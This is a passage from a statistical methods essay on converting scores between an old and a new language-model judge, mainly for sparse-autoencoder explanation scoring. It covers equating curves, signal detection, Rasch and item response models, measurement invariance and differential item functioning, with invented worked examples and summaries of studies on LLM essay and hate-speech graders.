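Another option is to fix the end points and estimate only the middle. Livingston and Kim (2008), in *Small-Sample Equating by the Circle-Arc Method*, proposed drawing an arc of a circle through two end points chosen in advance and one middle point taken from the data. Their later chapter, *New Approaches to Equating With Small Samples* (2009), gives the formulas. For the invented example the points are (0.50, 0.50), (0.80, 0.74) and (1, 1), and the arc is

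$$y = 1.77-\sqrt{2.2058-(x+0.27)^2}$$

The two judges' scores at an end point need not be equal. If shuffled explanations averaged 0.53 with the new judge and 0.51 with the old one, the arc could start at (0.53, 0.51).

The table compares the results for the invented example. The two logit rows are approximate because they use only the means and standard deviations. A real study would transform all 200 scores first.

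| Conversion | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.440 | 0.580 | 0.760 | 0.940 |
| Regression | 0.421 | 0.570 | 0.761 | 0.953 |
| Linear | 0.365 | 0.540 | 0.765 | 0.990 |
| Linear on the logit scale | 0.402 | 0.551 | 0.765 | 1.000 |
| Linear on a logit scale that starts at chance | 0.500 | 0.577 | 0.766 | 1.000 |
| Circle arc | 0.500 | 0.596 | 0.761 | 1.000 |

At 0.82, the six results lie within 0.006 of each other. At 0.64, they range from 0.540 to 0.596, a spread far larger than the standard error.

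The circle arc's slope at the mean is only 1.04, so the converted scores have a standard deviation of about 0.083 instead of the old judge's 0.10, which would make the share of features above a high cut-off too low. The arc also curves upwards, so the original SAE's converted scores average about 0.746 rather than 0.74. That difference of 0.006 is nearly a third of the gain the group is trying to measure. The group can avoid this error by comparing the newer SAE's converted average with 0.746.

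The arc can also turn downwards when the two means are very different, so Benton and Carroll developed odds-transform equating. Their curve always rises and passes through both end points and the means, and in one version its slope at the mean also equals the ratio of the standard deviations. The logit scale that starts at chance has the same properties when the slope is set as in the table, so it seems the better choice for a group that has to convert scores for poor explanations as well as good ones. A smoothed equipercentile curve can follow the data more closely where there are enough features, but it can't make up for the missing data near chance. Running both judges on some deliberately vague or partly wrong explanations would improve the conversion there more than any formula would.

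### Corrections for essay graders

*LLM Judges as Raters* tested several conversions on language models that grade essays. Twelve judges from four companies scored 2,377 essays. Of these, 977 were Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, and the rest were English school essays. Each judge scored each essay three times, except for one model that became unavailable before the English part.

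On ENEM's scale of 0 to 1,000, the most lenient judge averaged 30 points above the human scores and the most severe averaged 189 below, a range of 219 points. The correlations did not reveal this difference, because all 12 judges correlated with the human scores at between 0.47 and 0.56. On the English essays, the gap between the highest and lowest judge averages was 15% to 33% of the scale, while two trained human graders differed by about 1%.

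The panel included five pairs of older and newer models:

| Replacement | Change in mean score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 → 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 → 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite → Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B → Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five shifts were larger than chance would explain. The two Sonnet updates moved scores in opposite directions, so the correction for one update does not predict the correction needed for the next.

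The study then fitted corrections on 100 essays with human scores and tested them on 400 others, repeating this over 200 random splits. This analysis was exploratory and not preregistered. The figures are root-mean-square errors in predicting a single essay's human score, averaged over the judges.

| Correction | Error in points |
|---|---|
| None | 191 |
| Mean | 160 |
| Linear | 154 |
| Equipercentile | 178 |

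A mean correction based on only 10 essays already reduced the error to 167. The study attributes the poor equipercentile result to overfitting, but there is a simpler explanation. After a conversion that matches the mean and standard deviation, the typical difference between converted and target scores is

$$s_y\sqrt{2(1-r)}$$

while for regression it is $s_y\sqrt{1-r^2}$. The study's figures imply that the human scores had a standard deviation of about 180, and the judges' correlations average 0.515. The formulas then give about 177 for a conversion that matches the distributions and 154 for regression, almost exactly the errors reported for the equipercentile and linear corrections. What the study calls linear equating was therefore probably a regression. If so, the equipercentile error would remain near 177 however many essays the researchers used, and the comparison is no evidence that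 a straight line suits these judges better than a curve.

At a correlation of 0.5, the formula for matched distributions gives an error of exactly $s_y$, the same as ignoring the judge and assigning every essay the average human score. The raw scores had a slightly larger error, and equipercentile conversion reduced it to roughly $s_y$.

Average scores were much easier to correct. If an organisation had replaced Sonnet 4.5 with 4.6, its average would have fallen by 133 points with no change in the essays. Correcting each version's scores using 100 essays reduced the expected fall to 0.1 points, and the corrected average was within 13 points of the right value in 95% of simulated replacements.

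A mean correction only partly fixed pass/fail decisions. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all essays passed on their human scores but failed on Nova Lite's uncorrected scores. The correction reduced this to 10%, but another 16% of essays now passed despite failing on their human scores. It removed most of Nova Lite's severity but didn't reduce its disagreement with the human scores about which essays were good.

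A single correction can also be wrong at the ends of the scale. On two of the four sets of English essays, all 11 judges were relatively more severe on better essays. The third set showed no such pattern, and on the fourth the pattern was mostly reversed. Sorting the essays by one human grader's scores and measuring severity against a second grader's prevented a false result from regression to the mean. A curved conversion could correct for such patterns, but each set of essays would need its own.

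These corrections used human scores as their target. Human scores contain errors, and the judges agreed with them only moderately. Two interpretability judges that score the same explanations on the same passages may agree with each other much more closely, as GPT-5-mini and GPT-5 did. The large difference between correcting averages and correcting single scores should also apply to such judges, since it follows from the formulas.

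### Why matched distributions don't make scores agree

Züfle and colleagues reached nearly the opposite ranking of methods because they judged a conversion by how well it matched the distribution of human scores, not by its error on single items. Their judges rated recorded conversations between strangers, and the target was a score based on the speakers' own answers to a survey. With 32 anchor conversations, the remaining Wasserstein distances were:

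| Conversion | Random anchors | Optimised anchors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Least-squares regression | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Matching the lowest and highest scores | 1.11 | 0.81 |
| Matching the mean and standard deviation | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Line fitted to minimise the distance itself | 0.48 | 0.41 |

When the anchors were random, regression gave a worse match than no conversion. This is expected because regression squeezes scores together when the correlation is low, and the best correlation between any judge and the human scores was 0.32. Matching the lowest and highest scores did worst because it depends on only two of the 32 conversations.

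Züfle and colleagues publish a fixed set of 32 anchor conversations and recommend matching the mean and standard deviation for each new judge. On their second dataset, 200 conversations with an AI or human agent about a flight, this conversion reduced the average distance between the judges' distributions from 1.44 to 0.29 for overall success, from 3.08 to 0.61 for how human the agent sounded, and from 2.31 to 0.84 for competence at the task. Some of the reduction may be mechanical, because a conversion that compresses every judge's scores also shrinks the distances between their distributions.

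An increasing conversion keeps each judge's ranking, so if two judges rank a pair of items in opposite orders, they will still do so after the conversion. Matching the distributions guarantees only that both judges give the same mix of high and low scores.

In the invented example, the linear conversion gives both judges' scores a mean of 0.74 and a standard deviation of 0.10 on the original SAE. The root-mean-square difference between a feature's converted score and its old score is still about 0.055, so the 95% margin for a single feature is roughly 0.11. If the scores follow a bivariate normal distribution, about 27 of the 200 features score above 0.85 with each judge, but only about 18 do so with both.

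## Modelling judges, explanations and texts separately

A total score shows how many answers a judge got right, but not which ones. The individual answers show whether a new judge follows explanations better or just says yes more often, and which passages it finds hard. The methods for analysing these answers come from psychology and educational testing. No published study seems to have used these methods to link two interpretability judges.

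In the invented example, the old judge accepts 70% of activating passages (its hit rate) and 22% of non-activating ones (its false-alarm rate), so its balanced accuracy is (0.70 + 0.78)/2 = 0.74. The new judge accepts more of both, 90% and 30%, and its balanced accuracy is 0.80.

### Better discrimination or a readier yes

Signal detection theory can separate these two changes. It assumes that each passage gives the judge some amount of evidence for a yes, and that the judge says yes when the evidence exceeds a threshold. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to language models, gives the standard formulas for a hit rate $H$ and a false-alarm rate $F$:

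$$d' = z(H)-z(F),\qquad c=-\tfrac12\big(z(H)+z(F)\big)$$

Here $z$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The sensitivity $d'$ is the distance, in standard deviations, between the average evidence from activating passages and that from non-activating passages. It is zero for a judge that guesses. The criterion $c$ is the position of the threshold, which is positive for a judge biased toward answering no and negative for one biased toward yes.

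| Invented data | Old judge | New judge |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Sensitivity | 1.30 | 1.81 |
| Criterion | +0.12 | −0.38 |

The new judge discriminates better than the old one and has a lower criterion for answering yes. It would score 0.815 with its own sensitivity and the old judge's criterion, and 0.727 with the old judge's sensitivity and its own criterion. All of the gain therefore comes from better discrimination, and the lower criterion reduces the new judge's score by about 0.015.

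Plain accuracy would not reflect the change on SAEBench's mix of 4 activating and 10 random passages. If the random passages contain no activations and the rates stay the same, both judges would average 10.6 correct answers out of 14, or 0.757.

Real judges can make one kind of error much more often than the other. In Zhu's test, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 10.4% of the checklist points that were absent from the answers and rejected 0.1% of those that were present. By the formulas above, these rates give a sensitivity of about 4.3 and a criterion of about −0.9.

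The criterion depends on the prompt as well as the judge. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested manipulations meant to bias the answers of language models identifying AI-written texts. The criterion shifted reliably in all 14 comparisons, but sensitivity shifted reliably in only 3. Changing the order of the answer options moved the criterion by 0.78 on average, more than the 0.50 difference between the two invented judges' criteria. A research group might therefore bring a new judge's criterion close to the old one's by adjusting the prompt, though it would then need to rescore the anchor set.

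These formulas assume that the evidence varies equally for both kinds of passage. Activating passages may well vary more, since some activate the feature strongly and others barely. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) gives a version for unequal spreads:

$$d_a=\sqrt{\frac{2}{1+s^2}}\,\big(s\,z(H)-z(F)\big)$$

where $s$ is the spread for non-activating passages divided by the spread for activating ones. If $s$ were 0.8 for both invented judges, their sensitivities would be 1.32 and 1.71, and the gain would shrink from 0.51 to 0.40. One pair of rates can't show what $s$ is, so the group would have to ask the judges for confidence ratings.

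Estimating sensitivity for a single feature raises another problem, because $z$ is infinite when a rate is 0 or 1. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes the usual correction, which adds half a hit to the count and one passage to the total. A judge that accepts all 4 activating passages then gets a hit rate of 4.5/5 = 0.90. With so few passages, the correction largely determines the result, so it is better to estimate sensitivity over many features.

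### Adding explanations and passages to the model

Signal detection treats all activating passages as alike, but some are harder than others. In Zhu's data, 5 of the 130 checklist points accounted for 25 of the judge's 85 errors. Item response theory, a family of models from educational testing, gives every item its own difficulty. Its simplest member is the Rasch model, and the many-facet version adds a term for the judge:

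$$\ln\frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{wrong})}=\theta_e+\alpha_j-\delta_p$$

Here $\theta_e$ is the explanation's quality, $\alpha_j$ the judge's ability and $\delta_p$ the passage's difficulty, all in log-odds (logits). If they are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.5, the log-odds are 1, so the judge is right 73% of the time.

A single ability parameter per judge isn't enough to model detection scores. On activating passages, the new judge's log-odds of a correct answer are 1.35 higher than the old judge's (2.20 against 0.85). On non-activating passages, they are 0.42 lower (0.85 against 1.27). The model therefore needs another term, $\kappa_j s_p$, where $s_p$ is +1 for activating passages and −1 for non-activating passages, and $\kappa_j$ is the judge's tendency to say yes. Estimated from these pooled rates, the new judge's ability is about 0.47 higher than the old judge's, and its tendency to say yes is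 about 0.88 higher.

Explanation quality is also hard to separate from passage difficulty in detection tests, because each feature usually has one explanation and its own passages. A good explanation tested on hard passages can score the same as a poor one tested on easy passages. The group can separate the two by testing several explanations, including some deliberately vague ones, on the same passages. Otherwise $\theta_e$ measures the explanation and its passages together, which is still enough to compare two judges that scored the same material.

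With only two judges, the estimate of the difference in ability depends, like McNemar's test, only on the passages that one judge got right and the other got wrong:

$$\hat\alpha_{\text{new}}-\hat\alpha_{\text{old}}=\ln\frac{n_{\text{new only}}}{n_{\text{old only}}}$$

The invented study has 10,000 activating passages. If the new judge alone is right on 2,100 of them and the old judge alone is right on 100, the difference between the judges is ln(2,100/100), or 3.04 logits. The pooled rates give a difference of only 1.35 logits because averaging over easy and hard passages makes the judges look more alike.

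Joint maximum likelihood, which estimates every passage's difficulty along with the judges' abilities, would give 6.09, exactly twice this difference. Adding passages wouldn't reduce the error, because each one adds another unknown difficulty. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) avoids the method for this reason. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) defends it for a fixed panel of models because it ranks items almost exactly as a better method does (rank correlations of at least 0.991), but a conversion needs the right distances as well as the right order. With two judges, a group should use the formula above or treat the difficulties as random draws from a distribution.

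### A slope for each judge

The Rasch model assumes that better explanations help both judges equally. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) notes that the standard many-facet model treats raters as equally consistent, and that generalised versions relax this. For detection, the simplest extension gives each judge a slope $a_j$:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{wrong})}=a_j(\theta_e-\delta_p)+\alpha_j$$

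Suppose an old judge has a slope of 1 and an ability of 1.05, and a new judge has a slope of 2 and an ability of 1.39. On passages of average difficulty:

| Explanation quality | Old judge | New judge |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| 0 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| +0.5 | 0.82 | 0.92 |

The new judge is better with good explanations and worse with poor ones, perhaps because it follows both more literally.

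In the running example, the slopes are probably almost equal, even though the new judge's scores are less spread out. The old judge's standard deviation of 0.10 around 0.74 and the new judge's 0.08 around 0.80 are both about half a logit. The new judge's scores are closer together mainly because they are closer to the maximum.

None of these equations has a floor at chance, so they predict scores below 0.50 for bad enough explanations. Multiple-choice tests have a similar problem, which the three-parameter model solves by adding a guessing rate. For detection, that rate could be the share of passages a judge accepts when given shuffled explanations, calculated separately for activating and non-activating passages.

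### Testing whether both judges measure alike

Measurement invariance means that explanations of equal quality have the same chance of each result under either judge. Psychometricians test for it by adding one restriction at a time to a statistical model and checking how much worse the model fits. The items here have to be kinds of passages, such as strongly activating, weakly activating and random ones, because each judge gives only one answer per passage.

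First, both judges' answers must reflect the same dimension. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) warns that an item that rewards two abilities would blend them in the estimate. Chen's fuzzing examples could have this problem, because the number of marks gave away the answer and so they could reward counting the marks as well as reading the explanation. In the running example, the two judges' scores would correlate at 0.75 on fresh passages, with reliabilities of 0.84 and 0.75. Dividing 0.75 by the square root of the product of the reliabilities gives 0.94, so the judges seem to measure nearly the same thing. If this corrected correlation were far below 1, no conversion would make sense and the group would have to start a new series.

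The next condition is that the judges have equal slopes. If the slopes differ, a gap of half a logit between two explanations under one judge doesn't correspond to half a logit under the other. The group then can't compare the size of improvements across judges until it has rescaled them, because adding a constant to one judge's scores leaves the gaps unchanged.

The last step is equal difficulties, apart from an overall difference in the judges' ability. The running example fails here, since the old judge finds activating passages harder and the new judge finds non-activating ones harder. This rules out a single conversion of total scores, because the right conversion depends on where an SAE's improvement came from. The newer SAE's score of 0.82 with the new judge could arise in two ways:

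| New judge's hit and false-alarm rates | Balanced accuracy | Converted to the old judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.94 and 0.30 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| 0.90 and 0.26 | 0.82 | 0.76 |

The last column shows the scores after shifting the log-odds for each kind of passage by the difference between the judges on the original SAE. With this adjustment, the newer SAE's gain over 0.74 is about 0.05 in one case and under 0.02 in the other. Any conversion of total scores gives the same result in both cases.

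Two questionnaire studies ran such tests, measuring fit with the comparative fit index (CFI), which is 1 for a perfect fit. A common rule of thumb allows the CFI to drop by 0.01. *Building Resilience to Misinformation* (2026) compared answers from the United States and Singapore. The CFI fell by 0.003 when slopes were held equal and by a further 0.008 when intercepts, which correspond to difficulties here, were held equal. The paper treats both drops as acceptable. *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025) compared men and women in data simulated by language models. The CFI fell from 0.954 to 0.953 and then to 0.932, and the paper reports only limited evidence for the last step.

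Both studies looked at changes in fit because a p-value mostly reflects the amount of data. The two invented judges disagree about 2,200 of the 10,000 activating passages. With that many disagreements, a difference of 0.009 in hit rate would be statistically significant if the answers were independent, even though it would change balanced accuracy by less than 0.005.

A group should instead decide beforehand how large a difference matters. *LLM Judges as Raters* counted a judge as differing from the human standard only if the difference exceeded 0.3 logits and its 99% interval excluded 0.1. Eleven of its 12 judges met this criterion. It would be too lax for the invented example, where the group wants to detect a gain of 0.02. At a score of 0.74, a difference of 0.3 logits changes the score by about 0.05.

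### Linking through the model's parameters

Item response models fitted separately to two judges can have different scales. Adding 1 to the quality of every explanation and the difficulty of every passage leaves a model's predictions unchanged, so the two models can have different zero points. If the models include slopes, their units can differ too.

In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) fitted a model to each judge's ratings. They fixed the scale by assuming that quality has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and they argue that this makes quality estimates comparable across judges. But it also gives every judge's scale the same centre, so if one judge rated everything higher than another, the difference would show up in the thresholds between ratings, not in the quality estimates.

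Joint estimation solves the problem by fitting one model to both judges' answers, so that the shared explanations and passages define a common scale. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) uses a similar principle. It calibrates subsets of a benchmark separately, but the same language models answer every item, so the scales can be linked through the models. The drawback of joint estimation is that each new judge changes the estimates for the old ones, including any already published.

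Fixed-parameter calibration keeps the old estimates and fits only what is new. *Growing Pains* (Habba, Itzhak and colleagues, 2026) used it to add datasets to a suite of benchmarks without rerunning earlier models. With 100 anchor questions per dataset, the method predicted models' full scores to within 2 to 3 percentage points. The rank correlation with the full results was 0.94 on the Open LLM Leaderboard suite, the same as with joint estimation. The paper linked benchmarks rather than judges, but a group could do something similar by fixing the qualities and difficulties estimated from older judges and using the anchor set to estimate only the new judge's ability, slope and tendency to say yes. The group could then use the new judge's answers about a newer SAE to estimate explanation qualities on the old scale, and from those calculate the score the old judge would have given.

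But the old estimates have to be accurate, and one old judge's answers aren't enough to estimate the difficulty of each passage accurately. On the Open LLM Leaderboard suite, results were unstable with 25 reference models and became reliable at roughly 100, although 25 were enough on MMLU. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* found that item difficulties from two separate groups of 500 models correlated at 0.99. An interpretability group could run several cheap open-weight judges on its anchor set, or estimate difficulties for kinds of passages instead of individual ones.

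The Stocking–Lord method, named after Martha Stocking and Frederic Lord, links two models after a group has fitted them separately. It suits the anchor-test design, in which the same small judge ran alongside both the old judge and the new one. Each fit predicts the small judge's average score, $T(\theta)$, for explanations of quality $\theta$. The method finds the stretch $A$ and shift $B$ that bring the two curves closest together over a range of qualities:

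$$\min_{A,B}\sum_k\Big[T_{\text{old}}(\theta_k)-T_{\text{new}}\Big(\frac{\theta_k-B}{A}\Big)\Big]^2$$

A quality of $\theta$ in the new fit then becomes $A\theta+B$ on the old scale. The method matches average scores, so a mismatch on activating passages can cancel an opposite mismatch on non-activating passages. The group should therefore also compare the curves for each kind of passage separately.

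### What studies of language-model judges found

Several studies in 2026 fitted such models to language-model judges. Most of those judges rated quality without an answer key, so a judge's parameter reflects severity or bias rather than ability. *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) is an exception and the closest match to detection. In that study, 17 open-weight models sorted students' answers into five categories, and experts had already categorised the same answers. The study used a Rasch model with an extra term for how well each grader did on each question.

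Splitting the answers in half gave two estimates of the graders' abilities that correlated at more than 0.99. Splitting the graders in half gave two estimates of difficulty that correlated at only 0.79. So graders' abilities are much easier to estimate than the difficulty of single items, at least with this many graders and items.

Accuracy also fell faster for some graders than for others as the answers got harder, and these rates of decline, or slopes, correlated at 0.84 across two datasets. This suggests that a judge's slope is fairly stable. Cong and colleagues left slopes out of their model because a separate slope for each student answer would have added too many parameters. A slope for each grader would have added only 17 and would have fitted their finding better. Part of the decline follows from how difficulty is defined, since the hardest answers are the ones that most graders got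 wrong. On one dataset, the most accurate grader on the hardest fifth of answers was Gemma-3-12B, at 16.6%, which is below the 20% expected from choosing among five categories at random.

Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, placed nine language models on an existing human scale for hate speech. They fixed the scores of the comments and the difficulties of the ten survey questions at values estimated from human ratings, then fitted each model's severity. Fixed-parameter calibration would handle a new judge in much the same way. All nine models flagged comments more readily than the median human rater. In a larger set of 33 models, more capable models tended to be stricter (correlation 0.52).

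The models' severity also varied by question. In 30 of the 90 combinations of model and question, it differed significantly from what the model's overall severity predicted. The models were generally stricter than expected about genocide, violence and dehumanisation and more lenient about the general label "hate speech". Reversing the order of the questions made four models significantly stricter and nearly halved GPT-OSS 120B's odds of choosing the higher of two neighbouring ratings.

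In *LLM Judges as Raters*, differences in the judges' average severity accounted for 16.7% of the variation in essay scores. Another 14.3% came from particular judges being harsher or more lenient on particular essays, which no correction for average severity can remove. Paraphrasing the scoring guide also changed the severity ranking, whose rank correlation with the original order was 0.89 in Portuguese but only 0.56 in English.

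Choi and colleagues studied prompt wording more closely by giving each version its own slope and thresholds. The versions differed only in typos, line breaks or a few synonyms, yet none of the seven judges met the standards for consistency and reliability on every criterion. They also took a reliability below 0.7 as a sign that a model lacks the basic ability to judge, but Zhu objects that reliability depends on the material as well as the judge.

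Judges can agree about quality but disagree about what is hard to judge. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, fitted separate many-facet models to human and language-model ratings of 1,600 news summaries. They called a rating task hard if the ratings were far from the fitted model's predictions. Between expert raters and the larger language models, the rank correlation was 0.69 for estimated quality but only 0.09 for estimated hardness. Noise in the hardness measure must explain some of the gap. Still, two interpretability judges could likewise agree on which explanations are good but find different passages hard, and they would then fail the last step of the invariance test.

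Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, went further and included the biases in the ranking model, using data from MT-Bench, which compares chatbots. Adjusting for answer position, answer length and favouritism towards a judge's own model family changed the ranking noticeably (Kendall's τ between the adjusted and unadjusted rankings was 0.80). However, they report that the adjustment raised the models from the judge's own provider most, which is the opposite of what removing favouritism should do. Without an answer key, it is hard to tell whether such an adjustment makes the ranking more accurate. Detection has an answer key, so a group can check an adjusted model's predictions against the judge's correct and incorrect answers on held-out passages.

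## Finding the features and texts on which the judges differ

A conversion fitted to a whole SAE can be right on average but wrong for every kind of feature in it. Testing organisations check for this by comparing conversions across groups of test takers, then looking for individual questions that favour one group. Nobody appears to have published either check for a pair of interpretability judges, so the methods here come from educational testing and health surveys.

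### Whether one conversion fits every kind of feature

In the invented example, 120 of the 200 features respond to a single token wherever it occurs, and the other 80 depend on context.

| Invented data | Features | Old judge | New judge | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-token | 120 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.030 |
| Context-dependent | 80 | 0.68 | 0.785 | 0.105 |
| All | 200 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.060 |

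The new judge gains much more on context-dependent features than on single-token ones. The gains also differ in log-odds (0.54 for context-dependent features and 0.18 for single-token ones), so the difference isn't just because single-token features were already closer to the maximum.

Dorans and Holland (2000), in *Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests*, introduced the root-mean-square difference (RMSD) to measure how far the conversions for separate groups depart from the overall one. For a new score $x$ it is

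$$\text{RMSD}(x)=\frac{1}{s_y}\sqrt{\sum_g w_g\,\big[e_g(x)-e(x)\big]^2}$$

where $e_g$ is the conversion for group $g$, $e$ is the overall conversion, $w_g$ is the group's share of the features, and $s_y$ is the old judge's standard deviation. A second measure, the REMSD, averages the squared differences over all scores before taking the root.

With mean conversions, the difference is the same at every score. The overall conversion subtracts 0.06, which is 0.03 too much for single-token features and 0.045 too little for context-dependent ones. The root-mean-square difference is

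$$\sqrt{0.6\times0.03^2+0.4\times0.045^2}=0.037$$

or 0.37 of the old judge's standard deviation of 0.10.

With linear conversions, the RMSD can vary from score to score. Dorans and Holland show that if all the lines are parallel, it depends only on how far each group's mean is from the overall mean, in standard deviations. Context-dependent features are 0.60 standard deviations below average with the old judge and 0.19 below with the new one. Single-token features are 0.40 above average with the old judge and 0.125 above with the new one. If both lines have the overall slope of 1.25, the RMSD is 0.34.

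Testing organisations compare these values with the rounding threshold. In the invented example, the threshold is 0.005, or 0.05 standard deviations, and the RMSD of 0.37 standard deviations is more than seven times as large.

The estimate also needs a margin of error. Von Davier, Manalo and Rijmen (2008), in *Theoretical and Empirical Standard Errors for Two Population Invariance Measures*, compared men and women on two forms of a licensing exam, with about 5,400 people per form. The RMSD never exceeded 0.05, which was below the threshold of 0.07. But at most scores the 95% confidence interval extended above the threshold, so the data couldn't rule out a difference that mattered. The standard error of the REMSD was about 0.04 for 2,500 people and 0.10 for 500.

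A linking study needs far fewer features than this because both judges score each one. In the invented example, the differences between the judges' scores have a standard deviation of about 0.038 within each kind of feature, so the RMSD of 0.37 has a 95% margin of only about 0.05.

The RMSD can't be negative, so chance alone pushes it above zero, and pushes it higher when the group divides its features into more kinds. If the 200 features fell into 20 equal-sized kinds with no real differences between the kinds, the RMSD would still be about 0.12. The group can estimate the effect of chance by shuffling the kind labels among the features and recalculating the RMSD. It should also define the kinds before comparing the judges, using the activations rather than the scores. For example, it could call a feature single-token if the same token has the strongest activation in at least 90% of the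 feature's activating passages.

### What an uneven shift does to a comparison

Suppose another SAE has features of the same quality, but 80% of them are context-dependent instead of 40%. The old judge would give it an average score of 0.70, and the new judge would give it 0.79. Subtracting 0.06 from the new score gives 0.73, a false gain of 0.03 over the old judge's score.

This could reverse the invented group's main result. The mean conversion changed the newer SAE's score from 0.82 to 0.76, a gain of 0.02. But if 80% of its features depend on context, the conversion should subtract 0.09, which gives 0.73, a loss of 0.01.

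The kind of feature accounts for nearly half of the variance in the differences between the two judges' scores. This is a more useful warning sign than the correlation between the judges, which is 0.85 for all the features together and about 0.90 within each kind. Both correlations are respectable, so you wouldn't notice the problem from them.

An average over groups can also hide a large difference in a small group. Moses reports this objection from Kolen and Brennan, who suggest comparing two groups' conversions directly. Suppose the shift for 10 of the 200 features is 0.10 larger than for the rest. The root-mean-square difference is only 0.022, but the overall conversion is wrong by 0.095 for those 10 features, and would be equally wrong for an SAE made up only of such features.

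Converting each kind of feature separately removes the false gain, provided the shift for each kind is the same in both SAEs. However, the same new score then converts to two different values. A score of 0.80 becomes 0.77 for a single-token feature and 0.695 for a context-dependent one, so the converted score of a feature near the boundary between the two kinds can change by 0.075 depending on its label. This has little effect on an SAE's mean score but can easily change whether a feature passes a threshold.

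### Comparing answers at the same score

Comparing kinds of feature doesn't show which passages cause the difference between the judges. Testing organisations look for differential item functioning (DIF), a difference between groups on a question that remains after matching people on overall performance. *DIF Detection and Description* (Dorans and Holland, 1992) distinguishes DIF from impact, which is the difference in how well two groups do before any matching. The new judge's lead of 0.06 in the invented example is impact. A passage would show DIF if the new judge did better or worse on it than expected for a judge with its overall score.

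| Educational testing | Two judges |
|---|---|
| Groups of test takers | The old judge and the new judge |
| Test taker | A feature's explanation, as scored by one judge |
| Question | A kind of passage |
| Matching score | The share of the feature's other passages that the judge classified correctly |

As in the invariance tests, a "question" here means a kind of passage, not a single passage. One interesting kind is the near-miss, a passage that resembles what the explanation describes but doesn't activate the feature, like the defensive end passage in the football example.

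The choice of matching score can decide the result. To study near-misses, the group should match on the judge's success with the other non-activating passages rather than on balanced accuracy, which may seem the natural choice. The invented new judge answers yes more readily, by about 0.88 in log-odds, so matching on balanced accuracy would make every ordinary non-activating passage look about that much harder for it, and near-misses would seem special when they weren't. Scott, Fayers and colleagues (2010) call a related problem pseudo-DIF in *Differential item functioning (DIF) analyses of health-related quality of life instruments*. Because matching makes the totals equal, a real advantage on some questions forces an apparent disadvantage on others. With only two questions, the effects are equal and opposite, and no one can tell from the data which is real.

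### The Mantel–Haenszel and logistic-regression methods

Holland and Thayer (1986), in *Differential Item Functioning and the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure*, applied an existing method for contingency tables to this problem. It compares the two groups within each band of the matching score and then combines the bands. Suppose the invented group has 100 near-miss answers from each judge in each of three bands:

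| Matching score | Old judge right / wrong | New judge right / wrong | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 60 / 40 | 40 / 60 | 2.25 |
| Middle | 70 / 30 | 50 / 50 | 2.33 |
| High | 80 / 20 | 64 / 36 | 2.25 |

The common odds ratio is

$$\hat\alpha=\frac{\sum_k A_kD_k/T_k}{\sum_k B_kC_k/T_k}=\frac{18+17.5+14.4}{8+7.5+6.4}=2.28$$

where, in band $k$, $A_k$ and $B_k$ are the old judge's right and wrong answers, $C_k$ and $D_k$ are the new judge's, and $T_k$ is the total. At the same matching score, the old judge's odds of being right on a near-miss are 2.28 times the new judge's.

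The Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American testing organisation, rescales the result as

$$-2.35\,\ln\hat\alpha=-1.94$$

A negative value means the question is harder for the group under study, here the new judge. ETS counts a difference as large if the index's absolute value is at least 1.5 and significantly greater than 1. If the answers were independent, the standard error would be about 0.41 and this difference would qualify. But Zwick (2012), in *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures*, found that this strict rule often misses DIF even in large samples, so the absence of a flag is weak evidence that the judges agree.

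Odds ratios are hard to picture, so ETS also describes the size of DIF by standardisation, which averages the differences in the share of right answers across the bands. In the example, the new judge gets 19 fewer near-misses right per hundred than the old one.

The Mantel–Haenszel method works well here because the odds ratio is nearly the same in every band. If the new judge had been right on 45, 70 and 92 near-misses, it would be clearly worse in the low band and better in the high band. But the common odds ratio would be only 1.05 and the index −0.12, which would suggest that the judges don't differ.

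Logistic regression can find both patterns. Scott and colleagues give the model as

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+\beta_1\theta+\beta_2g+\beta_3g\theta$$

where $p$ is the probability of a right answer, $\theta$ is the matching score, and $g$ is 0 for the old judge and 1 for the new one. $\beta_2$ measures uniform DIF, which is the same at every score. $\beta_3$ measures non-uniform DIF, which changes with the score. For the answers in the table, $\beta_3$ would be close to zero and $\beta_2$ about −0.82, the same result as before with the sign reversed.

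Scott and colleagues suggest at least 200 respondents per group. They found no agreement on how large differential item functioning (DIF) has to be to matter. Two common rules measure how much adding the group to the model increases its $R^2$, the share of variation explained. One rule counts an increase of 0.035 as moderate, while the other requires 0.13. Researchers can avoid choosing between them by calculating how much DIF changes the scores they report.

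### When both judges answer about the same passages

Both methods assume that answers are independent. In a single-group linking study, this assumption is false in two ways, which cause errors in opposite directions.

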